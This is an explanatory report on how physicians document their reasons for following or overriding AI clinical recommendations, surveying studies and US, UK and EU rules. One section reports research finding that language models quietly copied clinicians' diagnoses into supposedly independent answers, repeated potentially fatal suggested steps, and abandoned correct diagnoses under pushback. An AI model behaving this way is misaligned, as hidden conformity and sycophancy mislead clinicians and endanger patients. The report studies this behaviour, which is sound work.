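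Disagreement with an AI system is harder to settle when the system is opaque, because the physician must either accept a recommendation she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say where it went wrong. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose that she consult another physician whenever the system's diagnosis differs from hers. Under their proposal, she can treat her diagnosis as confirmed if the two match.

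Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so agreement also needs justifying. Automation bias is a good reason to side with them. If the resident reads the flag and then agrees with it, her agreement adds little evidence that it is right. Kempt and Nagel anticipate that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could work backward to a matching one of her own. They propose software that only reacts to the physician's diagnosis, and they also appeal to physicians' ethics. The software is more dependable, since a physician may work backward without realizing it.

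Even when a clinician and an AI reach the same conclusion independently, both can be wrong. If the ward's thermometer is broken and reads normal, the resident and the software will both conclude that the patient has no fever. A note that gives the absence of fever as a reason at least allows the next physician to question it, which a note saying only "agree with AI" does not.

### Reasons invented afterward

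People are good at producing reasons for what they have already decided. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 critical care fellows (physicians in advanced training after residency) to think aloud while they treated sepsis cases with several AI displays. Some of the AI's plans surprised the fellows at first, and they then came up with new justifications for following them. In many other cases, a fellow agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced the decision. These denials may all have been accurate, but the fellows' notes would probably have read like independent reasoning, and nobody could have told from them whether the AI had influenced the decision.

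A stated reason can record what the clinician thought or justify what she did. The objection weakens the first use much more than the second. Even if the resident thought of the albuterol only while writing her note, she has still made claims that others can check. If she wrote "no source of infection on exam," she has claimed that she examined the patient, and if a chest X-ray then shows pneumonia, a colleague can ask what she heard in the lungs. An invented reason has to fit the same facts as a sincere one, and a clinician who cannot find a reason that fits has grounds to doubt her decision.

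The time of writing also matters, because a reason that the resident enters after the second lactate comes back may be influenced by the result. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Other people can use a stated reason to check whether the decision had adequate grounds, but it is weaker evidence that the clinician weighed those grounds at the time, especially if she wrote it late.

### The comparison with laboratory results

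Clinicians respond to dozens of laboratory results a day without justifying each response, so it may seem odd to ask them to justify their responses to software. Amann and colleagues compare the two. Laboratory tests and AI tools both produce results that feed into decisions, and the value of both depends on how well they perform. Laboratory scientists know which chemical reactions a test relies on, but they cannot explain why one patient's result came out as it did. An AI tool can often list the features behind an individual prediction, so by that standard it may be more transparent than a laboratory test.

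A recommendation leaves the physician less to decide than a lab result does. A potassium level of 2.9 is low, but the physician still has to decide what caused it and what to do. A pre-filled order for potassium tablets contains an answer to both questions. When she signs it, she adopts an interpretation she did not make, and the chart may not show that she considered it. A risk score falls between the two because it interprets the data but leaves the treatment open.

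Clinicians also explain their responses to laboratory results when those responses would puzzle a colleague. A physician who replaces a potassium of 2.9 doesn't need to explain why, but if she leaves it untreated, the next physician will expect a reason in the notes, perhaps that the sample was faulty and a repeat was normal. If clinicians followed the same custom with AI, they would give reasons when their response is surprising, the stakes are high or the tool has done most of the interpreting. This is a good argument against requiring a reason for every output. Such a requirement would also defeat its own purpose, because busy physicians would type "x" as their reason, as some did for the blood pressure alert.

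### Tools that act without a clinician

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel describe decision-support systems ranging up to fully autonomous ones, which leave few chances for a human to intervene in the diagnosis. These systems are the limiting case for the argument, because clinicians cannot give a reason for what is done for a particular patient if none of them decided it.

Suppose the hospital lets its sepsis software order a second lactate test whenever it flags a patient. Someone still has to judge that the output is good enough to act on, but now does so once, in advance, for a whole group of patients. The committee that authorizes the software has to decide which patients to exclude, how much harm an unnecessary blood test could do, and when a person must take over. Its members are the answerable people in the second premise, and their reasons belong in the hospital's policy. Berz similarly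 shifts part of the burden of justifying the use of ordinary tools from individual clinicians to those who design, approve and endorse the systems.

A committee can justify an automatic blood test in a paragraph, because a wrong one does the patient little harm. Automatic antibiotics would need a much stronger justification, since the committee would be deciding in advance that no fact about a future patient, such as the albuterol, should change the treatment. A clinician who overrides an automatic order also needs a reason specific to that patient. If a nurse cancels the automatic lactate test because the patient has just had one, the physician who expected the result will want to know why it is missing.

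An arrangement is harder to classify when a physician signs every order but has no time to read them. She has formally accepted each recommendation, but in practice the software is acting on its own, without the policy, exclusions and monitoring that a committee would have required if it had authorized this.

### The antibiotic justification trial

Other people can use a clinician's stated reasons, but giving them might also improve the decision itself, because a clinician who has to write a reason may notice that she doesn't have one. The best test of this idea, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016, did not involve AI. It concerned antibiotic prescribing for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, conditions for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

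The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. All received education on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned the practices to one or more of three interventions, or to none, for 18 months. "Accountable justification" required clinicians to write a reason for prescribing an antibiotic. "Suggested alternatives" used the record system to offer other treatments. "Peer comparison" used monthly emails to compare clinicians' prescribing with that of colleagues who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescriptions.

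*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes how the justification prompt worked in a pilot for the larger trial. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarized the guideline and asked for a reason in free text. It warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." If the clinician canceled the order, no reason was needed and the statement did not appear.

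In *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (2017), Linder, Meeker and colleagues followed the practices for 12 months after the interventions ended. The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. The follow-up used its own statistical model, which probably explains why its first figures differ slightly from the trial's last ones.

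| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Follow-up: start | Follow-up: 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

During the trial, prescribing fell by a statistically significant 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than with no intervention. Peer comparison also had a significant effect (5.2 points), but suggested alternatives did not. Prescribing fell by 11 points in the group with no intervention, so attributing the justification group's entire 18-point fall to the prompt would overstate its effect by more than a factor of two.

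In the pilot, the justification prompt had no significant effect. Among 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, with or without the prompt. Persell and colleagues suspect a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they know they are being studied. They also suggest that clinicians may have influenced one another, and that prescribing was already too low to fall much further. The estimate for the prompt was imprecise, and the true effect could have been anything from a halving to a doubling of the odds of a prescription. The pilot is therefore much weaker evidence than the larger trial and does little to contradict it.

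A year after the prompts stopped, the justification group's rate had risen to 10.2% and was no longer significantly better than that of practices with no intervention. Only peer comparison kept a significant advantage. CIDRAP reports that the researchers thought clinicians might have quickly noticed that the prompts were gone, whereas the peer comparison emails might have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Hospitals probably have to keep requiring a reason if they want the effect to last.

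Similar methods have had some success with children. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a systematic review of randomized trials, found that interventions with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

The trial's implications for AI recommendations are less clear, because the researchers knew which decision was usually right and demanded a reason only for the other one. Some clinicians may have thought harder about the patient, while others may have dropped the antibiotic to avoid typing or looking bad in front of colleagues. For a patient with a cold, the result was equally good. But an AI recommendation can be wrong, and if a hospital demands a reason only from clinicians who reject it, the same pressure will push them toward accepting it even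 when they should not. Jongsma and Sand's symmetrical burden of proof would therefore have a practical advantage as well as a philosophical one, because clinicians who had to give a reason for either response could not avoid the effort by clicking "accept."

### Committing to an answer first

A clinician can also give her reasons before she sees the AI's answer. The skin study by Xu and colleagues suggests that committing first protects clinicians against the tool's errors more than it raises their average performance. The benefit would be hard to notice in any one week if the tool is rarely wrong.

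Some clinicians would prefer this order anyway. One of the fellows who spoke to Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to look through the patient's data first and not rely on someone else's account of the patient's condition. Another would start with the usual treatment for a patient with an unusual heart rate, and think harder about the heart rate only if the treatment did not go well. Both wanted the AI to interrupt them after they had formed a judgment.

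A clinician who has committed to an answer may defend it. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, a 2026 interview study, cardiologists said they would trust or rely on the AI system if it confirmed their own view. The study warns that this confirmation bias can be as dangerous as automation bias. A clinician who consults the tool only for reassurance will count its agreement as support and dismiss its disagreement as a malfunction, so it will not help her when she is wrong.

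A clinician's first answer is useful only if the clinician treats a conflict with the AI as a reason to look again. In a stricter arrangement, the clinician and the AI would decide independently, and a second clinician, who has no first answer to defend, would settle any disagreement. This would work better for a scan that can wait an hour than for a patient whose blood pressure is falling, and it would not catch cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same mistake.

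### Interfaces that prompt reasoning

Instead of asking for a reason, designers can try to build a screen that makes the clinician think. Sivaraman and colleagues tested seven AI displays. One only recommended a treatment. Others showed the patient's risk of death, listed the features that made the case unusual, or reported what clinicians had done for similar patients. Each fellow in the study treated four difficult sepsis cases based on real patients, using a different display for each of three cases and no AI for the other.

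A display could shift a fellow's thinking merely by mentioning an option. One patient was a man in his seventies whose breathing was getting worse, possibly because he had received too much fluid. All the displays for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays, 12 considered starting a diuretic, and nine of them gave one. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered it.

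The list of unusual features had a different effect. For a woman in her sixties, it included a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. This apparent contradiction led four of the five fellows who saw it to spend extra time looking for other signs of how well her heart was working. They concluded that the valve disease had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid, which gave them a reason they could have put in a note. None of the six fellows without AI chose to give her more than a liter.

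Disagreement sometimes had the same effect. For another woman, a display favored giving neither fluids nor vasopressors. One fellow disagreed, considered why the patient might need vasopressors, and arrived at a possible diagnosis of hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease, which supported the fellow's plan to raise her blood pressure. Other rejections did not have this effect, because the fellow dismissed the output and continued as before.

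Displays of what other clinicians had done were more troubling. Sivaraman and colleagues saw four cases in which a fellow dropped a plan after learning that few clinicians had chosen it. Learning this might be a sensible prompt to reconsider, but a treatment's popularity is not a fact about the patient, so a note that gives it as the reason would be little better than one that cites the AI. The study did not score the fellows' decisions, so it can show that a display changed their reasoning but not that their patients would have fared better.

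Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, tried to get similar engagement from clinicians using chatbots. They first let seven clinicians use a chatbot however they liked on two complex written cases. The clinicians described the cases in detail but treated the chatbot as a reference book, scanning its answer for one item that confirmed what they thought and then moving on. The researchers then gave five other clinicians step-by-step instructions for two of the tasks. This group had to write a note to a specialist, as they would for a referral, and use it as their prompt.

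The second group engaged more deeply with the chatbot's answers. Physicians are used to writing to specialists, and doing so requires them to set out what they know and what they want to find out. The study had only 12 participants and gave the second group much closer guidance, so it cannot show that the note itself made the difference. The idea is still promising because the clinician produces documentation before the AI responds. Clinicians also found it easier to criticize the AI's reasoning when it was presented visually rather than as text, and they disliked probabilities and nested menus.

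### When the clinician's diagnosis misleads the model

A referral note usually includes the physician's own diagnosis, which can mislead a language model if the note is used as a prompt. To measure this effect, Lopez and colleagues ran 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 configurations of eight models, 20 times each. In one condition, the model received only the facts of the case. In the others, it also received a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

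The models' answers still shifted toward the clinician's. When the list came from experts and contained the correct diagnosis, the share of answers that included it rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain was probably copying. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, the share of answers with the correct diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 points compared with the facts alone. The fall was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations.

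Individual models differed widely from the average. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without its reasoning mode and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Newer models may therefore be less susceptible, but a physician who opens a chatbot on her phone may not know which model or setting she is using.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the poor next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues stress that this copying is hidden. A physician can see when a chatbot flatters her, but not when an item in its supposedly independent list came from her own prompt. If she then writes "AI assessment concurs" in the chart, a colleague will mistake her own opinion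 for two separate ones.

Arguing with a model did not reliably show who was right. In a further test, the researchers argued for a different diagnosis after the model had chosen one. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one, but it also switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning usually resisted, accepting about 27% of the good corrections and 6% to 7% of the bad ones. A physician therefore learns almost nothing about her patient by persuading GPT-4o, and she may still be right if she fails to persuade GPT-5.

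When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, GPT-5 regained its lost accuracy, and the benefit of expert input remained. The models also repeated mild and moderately harmful steps much less often, though GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list of diagnoses before entering any human reasoning.

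A physician can follow this advice and still commit first by writing down her assessment and keeping it out of the prompt, so that she and the model each answer before seeing the other's view. The evidence does not support always withholding her assessment, because good clinical reasoning improved the models' answers, and she may want the model to criticize her plan once it has produced its own. Lopez and colleagues used simulated exchanges, so they did not measure what real physicians would do with the answers.

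In the sepsis case, the resident could write "lactate likely due to albuterol, no source of infection on exam" in the chart, then give the chatbot only the patient's age, history, drugs, vital signs, exam findings and lab results. If the chatbot also suggests albuterol, without a hint from her, its answer is closer to a second opinion. If it suggests an infection she had not considered, her first assessment is already in the chart, and she can add what changed her mind.

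## What rules and professional guidance ask clinicians to record

State medical boards license American physicians and can discipline them for poor care or poor records. In April 2024, the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The report covers what a physician should be able to show after following or rejecting an AI recommendation. It is guidance for boards and has no legal force over physicians, but it is a good place to start because laws on medical AI mostly regulate hospitals and developers and leave open what the clinical note should contain.

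### Different duties for following and deviating

According to the FSMB report, a physician who follows an AI-suggested course of treatment should be prepared to explain why. A physician who chooses a different course should document the reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. In both cases, the record must reflect how the physician used the output or plans to use it.

Only a deviation from the AI's recommendation clearly requires a written reason. If the resident in the invented sepsis case had accepted the flag, "Sepsis flag reviewed, cultures sent, antibiotics started" would probably meet the report's standard, since it shows how she used the output. She would need a reason, but she wouldn't have to state it until somebody asked. If she held off on antibiotics, she would have to write down why. Law360, a legal news service, blurred this difference by reporting that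 doctors must explain their rationale whichever course they choose.

The gap is smaller in practice than in the wording. A physician who has accepted hundreds of flags is unlikely to remember a particular one when a complaint arrives months later. Unless she wrote down her reason, she may only be able to reconstruct it.

According to the FSMB's report, carrying out an AI recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. (The standard of care is the level of care the law expects from a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances.) The FSMB also considers failing to apply human judgment to an AI output a violation of a physician's professional duties. Yet it asks for less written evidence of judgment from a physician who accepts a recommendation than from one who rejects it, so a board reading the chart may be unable to tell whether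 a physician who accepted a recommendation considered it carefully.

One reason to treat acceptance and rejection differently is that a rejection is more likely to puzzle the next clinician, as an untreated low potassium result would. But this assumes that the tool is usually right, and most of the sepsis device's flags were false alarms. A physician who judged every flag correctly would have to write a reason for the large majority of them, and the requirement would be least clear for the few that led to treatment. The rule also makes acceptance less work than rejection, a problem that Jongsma and Sand's symmetrical burden of proof would avoid.

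### Acceptable reasons for disagreeing

The FSMB also says a physician's reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care. Read literally, this test is very narrow. The resident waited to give antibiotics because she thought waiting was better for this patient, but she could not honestly claim that giving them would have been substandard care. Many competent physicians would have given them to a patient with a raised lactate and a sepsis flag.

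Many clinical decisions have more than one acceptable answer. A patient may refuse the recommended drug, or may have done badly on it before. If physicians could reject only substandard advice, the AI's choice would become the default whenever it was acceptable. That would be hard to reconcile with the FSMB's position that AI assists clinical reasoning and does not replace it.

The word "generally" allows exceptions, and the report's discussion of black-box tools contains a better test. The FSMB expects a physician to explain why following or ignoring the output meets the standard of care. The resident can do that by pointing to her examination and the repeat lactate. The same test applies to both choices, and it allows two physicians to respond differently to the same flag without either being at fault.

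However, the same passage also calls for a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at its output, even if nobody can trace the calculation step by step. The sepsis device helps by summarizing the factors behind each flag. Other tools provide less information, and the FSMB also expects physicians to know about a tool's design and training data. When the Washington Medical Commission proposed an AI policy in 2024, the state's medical association objected to the burden of requiring physicians to know potentially proprietary information about algorithms (WSMA, 2024).

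This objection is a persuasive argument against requiring clinicians to explain the model, but it has little bearing on requiring them to give reasons about the patient.

### Which state boards have adopted the report

Every state medical and osteopathic board has members in the House of Delegates, according to FSMB (2024), so its vote shows broad support. But the FSMB does not license or discipline anyone, and each board decides whether to put the recommendations into its own policy.

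The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) repeats the FSMB's description of AI as a decision-support tool almost word for word, including the statement that practitioners who use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It leaves out the next sentences in the FSMB report, which cover giving a rationale and documenting a deviation.

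The longer version of the New Mexico Medical Board's policy, *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025), lists the FSMB report among its references. It requires physicians to tell patients when they use AI in their care, and it allows the board to impose penalties ranging from a letter of concern to revocation of a license. It does not require physicians to record why they followed or rejected a recommendation. A New Mexico physician could therefore face discipline for overseeing AI poorly, with no guidance in the policy on what to record as evidence of proper oversight.

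Other boards have used the report more loosely or focused on different problems. The Medical Board of California (2024) cited it as background when analyzing a bill on AI-written messages to patients. The North Carolina Medical Board (2018), in a documentation statement that it amended in January 2026, makes licensees responsible for the accuracy of notes produced with the help of AI. This concerns whether the note is correct rather than why the physician made a decision.

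*AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) presents a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards. Sherman, a lawyer at the FSMB, was giving personal views. Only 24 of the boards had put AI on their agendas since 2023, and most had not moved beyond awareness. Among other safeguards, Sherman suggests recording what the tool produced and what the human changed, though such a record would not include the reason for the change.

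The guidance may soon change. FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, and according to Sherman's timeline, a report will go to the House of Delegates in April 2027. The workgroup will focus on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision, so it may offer less guidance on ordinary AI recommendations.

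### British guidance

NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* advises organizations to keep clear audit trails that include how clinicians considered AI outputs, and to document any reasons for following or overriding recommendations. Under this guidance, the resident would record her reason whether or not she gave antibiotics. However, "any" could mean that every response needs a reason or only that clinicians should write down the reasons they have.

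The advice is meant to help hospitals defend claims. A clinician who forgets to record a reason may make her decision harder to defend, but she does not put the hospital's indemnity cover at risk. NHS Resolution's indemnity still applies when staff use AI outside approved processes, provided they are treating NHS patients in the course of their employment. It does not cover the defense of criminal charges where a willful departure from those processes amounts to gross negligence.

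NHS Resolution also wants organizations to know which tools, and which versions of them, were in use at a given time. Clinicians could seldom supply this information. If the hospital changed the sepsis software's threshold in March, anyone reviewing a flag from February would need to know what "high risk" meant then. It is sensible for the clinician to record facts about the patient and the hospital to record facts about the tool. The guidance also makes the organization responsible for ensuring that clinicians can interpret a recommendation, which is fairer than leaving each physician to investigate the software alone.

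British doctors also have general duties, whether or not they use AI. The General Medical Council, their regulator, sets these out in *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024. Patient records should usually include relevant clinical findings, the decisions made and the actions agreed, including decisions to take no action. Doctors can take a proportionate approach to the level of detail. Under this guidance, the resident's decision to withhold antibiotics would belong in the notes even if no software had flagged the patient.

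### Oversight and logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act* that most clinical AI tools, including diagnostic software and decision support, will probably count as high-risk. For high-risk systems, the Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital is normally a deployer.

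Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

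The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness of the bias is only a modest safeguard. Even the trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did worse when the chatbot gave them flawed advice. These articles don't require individual clinicians to record why they followed or overrode a recommendation, though a hospital could choose to require this as part of its oversight.

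Hospitals must also keep any logs under their control that a high-risk system generates automatically. They must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Six months is short for medicine because, as NHS Resolution points out, harm from an AI device may not become clear for several years. If a hospital had deleted its sepsis log by then, the resident's note might be the only evidence that anyone considered the flag.

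Dennstädt and colleagues also describe a duty to tell affected people who ask what role the AI played in a decision. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is narrower than the duty they describe. It covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare or sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Where the right applies, a clinician's recorded reason would make the explanation much easier to write.

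The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has replaced the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems with two later dates, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Dennstädt and colleagues (June 2026) and older articles give the original deadline. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which include medical devices. Sepsis software like that in the invented case would normally fall under the 2028 date, while an emergency triage system could fall under the 2027 date.

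Hospitals may need the extra time. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### American federal rules

Federal rules in the United States also apply mainly to the software's developers. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains the conditions to developers in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026.

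A developer can meet this condition by showing the evidence behind a recommendation, even if the physician never reads it. The FDA does not regulate medical practice, and its guidance does not set rules for the physician's note. The instructions for a cleared device such as the sepsis software can limit how clinicians use its flags, but they do not require clinicians to record what else they considered.

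A rule from ASTP, the federal office for health technology, comes closer to requiring such a record. Since January 2025, its criteria for certifying electronic record systems have required the systems to let users give feedback on some decision support. The systems must also be able to export that feedback together with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement covers what the rule calls evidence-based interventions, such as an alert that applies a blood pressure guideline. It does not cover predictive interventions, a separate category that includes most machine-learning tools.

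The rule therefore covers feedback on the simpler software but not on the kind whose errors are hardest to predict. It also places the duty on the company that makes the record system, and clinicians do not have to leave a comment. In December 2025, the office proposed cutting back its requirements for decision support, so anyone designing a system should check the criteria currently in force.

### The Right to Override Act

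Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, and it went to the health committee. The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to an AI output, so the term covers more than dismissing an alert in the software. A physician who ignored a sepsis flag and treated the patient for something else would have overridden it, regardless of what she clicked.

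Employers would have to let clinicians override an AI output whenever, in their professional judgment, an override was appropriate for the patient. They would also have to train staff in when and how to override outputs, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers to review the use of AI. An employer could not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalize a clinician for an override that met these requirements. Fines for breaking the employment provisions could reach $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations.

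The section on overriding does not require the clinician to give a reason. It would require the employer's policy to prohibit sharing "override data" on an identifiable clinician, except to inform the patient or for legal cases, including malpractice. Override data includes audit data and any other record of whether clinicians followed or deviated from AI outputs.

This restriction could make records more honest, because a physician may write a fuller reason if she does not expect a manager to use it to rank clinicians by how often they override the software. But it could also make it harder to learn from overrides. In the antibiotic trial, emails that compared clinicians with their colleagues had the most lasting effect, and a hospital might hesitate to send similar emails about AI. The bill would still allow hospitals to review the AI's own performance, and they would have to look for patterns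 such as incorrect outputs that clinicians frequently override.

### California's vetoed bill and its new law

California came close to enacting similar protections in 2026 with AB 2575, which would have prohibited employers from retaliating against healthcare workers for overriding or relying on decision support. The California Nurses Association and the Labor Federation sponsored the bill, and the state's medical and hospital associations were among its opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026).

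The bill would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier party of liability for the harm.

Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) describes an early version of the bill that would have required providers to link a disclosure about the AI tool in the health record of every patient whose care its output affected. The chart would have shown that AI played a part even if the clinician never mentioned it, but not what the clinician thought of the output. The list of requirements that the privacy committee considered two weeks later no longer included this link.

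The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) recorded a concern that the protection against retaliation might shield employees from any professional accountability. Legislators then limited it to retaliation "based solely" on a worker overriding or relying on the AI, and stated that workers still had to meet the standard of care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that he did not discuss the liability provision in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

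The governor's objection shows one use for a written reason. An official deciding whether an employer punished a nurse for an override or for poor care would need to know why she overrode the software. A reason she recorded at the time would be useful evidence, though someone with clinical expertise would still have to assess it.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the law requires health facilities and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when decision support informs their care. Holland & Knight adds that a violation counts as unprofessional conduct.

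AB 1979 protects a clinician's ability to disagree with an AI recommendation but leaves the documentation of her reasons to ordinary record-keeping. It also lacks the explicit protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have provided. A California physician who worries about how her employer will view an override therefore has a practical reason to justify it with facts about the patient, though even a good note may not protect her. The president of the California Labor Federation has said that work remains to be done on AI in healthcare (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*), so the legislature may well return to the subject.

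### Whether the note must mention the tool

The FSMB and NHS Resolution both want the record to show how clinicians used or considered an AI output. Some lawyers think a note doesn't need to mention the tool if it shows the clinician's assessment and plan. On this view, the note "Lactate likely due to albuterol, no source of infection on exam, repeat at 5:40" is complete because a colleague can judge the care from the findings, interpretation and next step it contains.

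This position has practical advantages. Clinicians do not normally list every reference book or calculator they consulted, and requiring them to mention every alert would fill the chart with entries nobody reads. The position also keeps attention on the patient, because a physician who has to write about the software may defend her response to it and neglect to explain the treatment. It is close to the General Medical Council's general advice on records.

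Even so, the argument holds only if the tool's output is available outside the note. It usually is for the sepsis flag, but if the clinician used a chatbot on a phone, the note may be the only trace of it in the patient's record.

Another problem with the argument is that the physician who takes over in the morning may see the flag and wonder whether anyone else saw it. A note as short as "Sepsis flag reviewed" would show that someone had.

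A note that doesn't mention the tool can also make the clinician's judgment look more independent than it was. The lawyers' approach is therefore most defensible when the software keeps its own record and the output did not affect the decision. The FSMB's approach gives later readers information they need when the output changed the plan, or when the clinician rejected a recommendation that a colleague is likely to see. How leaving the tool out of the note affects a negligence case is a separate question of evidence.

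The table compares the main rules and guidance by legal force and by what they require when a clinician accepts or deviates from a recommendation.

| Source | Legal force | Duty on acceptance | Duty on deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB report | Guidance to state boards; not binding on physicians | Be prepared to give a rationale; record how the output was used | Document the rationale and be prepared to defend it; record how the output was used |
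| New Mexico Medical Board policy | The board can discipline licensees for violations | Remain responsible for the decision; no specific duty to record a reason | Same |
| NHS Resolution guidance | Advice to NHS organizations on handling claims | Document any reasons for following the recommendation | Document any reasons for overriding it |
| General Medical Council, *Good medical practice* | Professional standards for UK doctors | Record findings, decisions and actions | Same, including decisions to take no action |
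| EU AI Act | Binding law; high-risk duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Hospital provides oversight and keeps logs for at least six months; no duty on the clinician to write a reason | Same; overseers must be able to override the output |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Nonbinding guidance to developers on a binding statute | None for the clinician's note | None for the clinician's note |
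| Federal certification rule | Condition of certification for record systems | System can export the action and any feedback for evidence-based interventions | Same |
| U.S. Senate, Right to Override Act | Bill introduced in October 2025 | No written reason required by its override rules | Same; employer must permit appropriate overrides |
| California AB 1979 | Binding law from January 1, 2027 | Facility preserves independent judgment; ordinary record-keeping applies | Same |
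| California AB 2575 | None; vetoed on September 30, 2026 | Would have protected reliance on the tool from retaliation | Would have protected overrides from retaliation |

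## When to write a reason, and how to record an accepted recommendation

A physician may see fifty AI outputs in a shift, too many to explain every response in writing. A written reason is worth its time if at least one of these statements is true:

- The output changed the plan.
- The clinician disagreed with the output.
- An error would be serious or hard to reverse.
- The patient falls outside the group the tool was made for.

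If none of them is true, an ordinary note on the patient's care is enough.

### Published guidance behind the test

The combined test is a synthesis, not an official standard, and some of its parts have more support than others. The conditions on changed plans and disagreement come mostly from the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026). The council asks doctors to note the use of AI wherever it influences a clinical decision, and to add their reasoning if they use AI outside usual practice, or if they don't follow a recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient. Asking for a reason whenever an accepted output changed the plan goes further than the council does. This extra step is included because automation bias is hardest to rule out when a clinician has replaced her own plan with the software's.

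The condition on serious errors adapts advice written for other purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) recommend fuller records as a system gains influence, from editing a leaflet to ranking treatments. They also consider whether staff would probably find an error in time or whether it could affect an urgent decision. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello advises documenting the reasons for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Her risk assessment covers how severe the harm could be and how good a chance people have to catch an error, but she uses it to decide which tools to adopt and how closely to oversee them. Applying it to individual notes is part of this report's synthesis.

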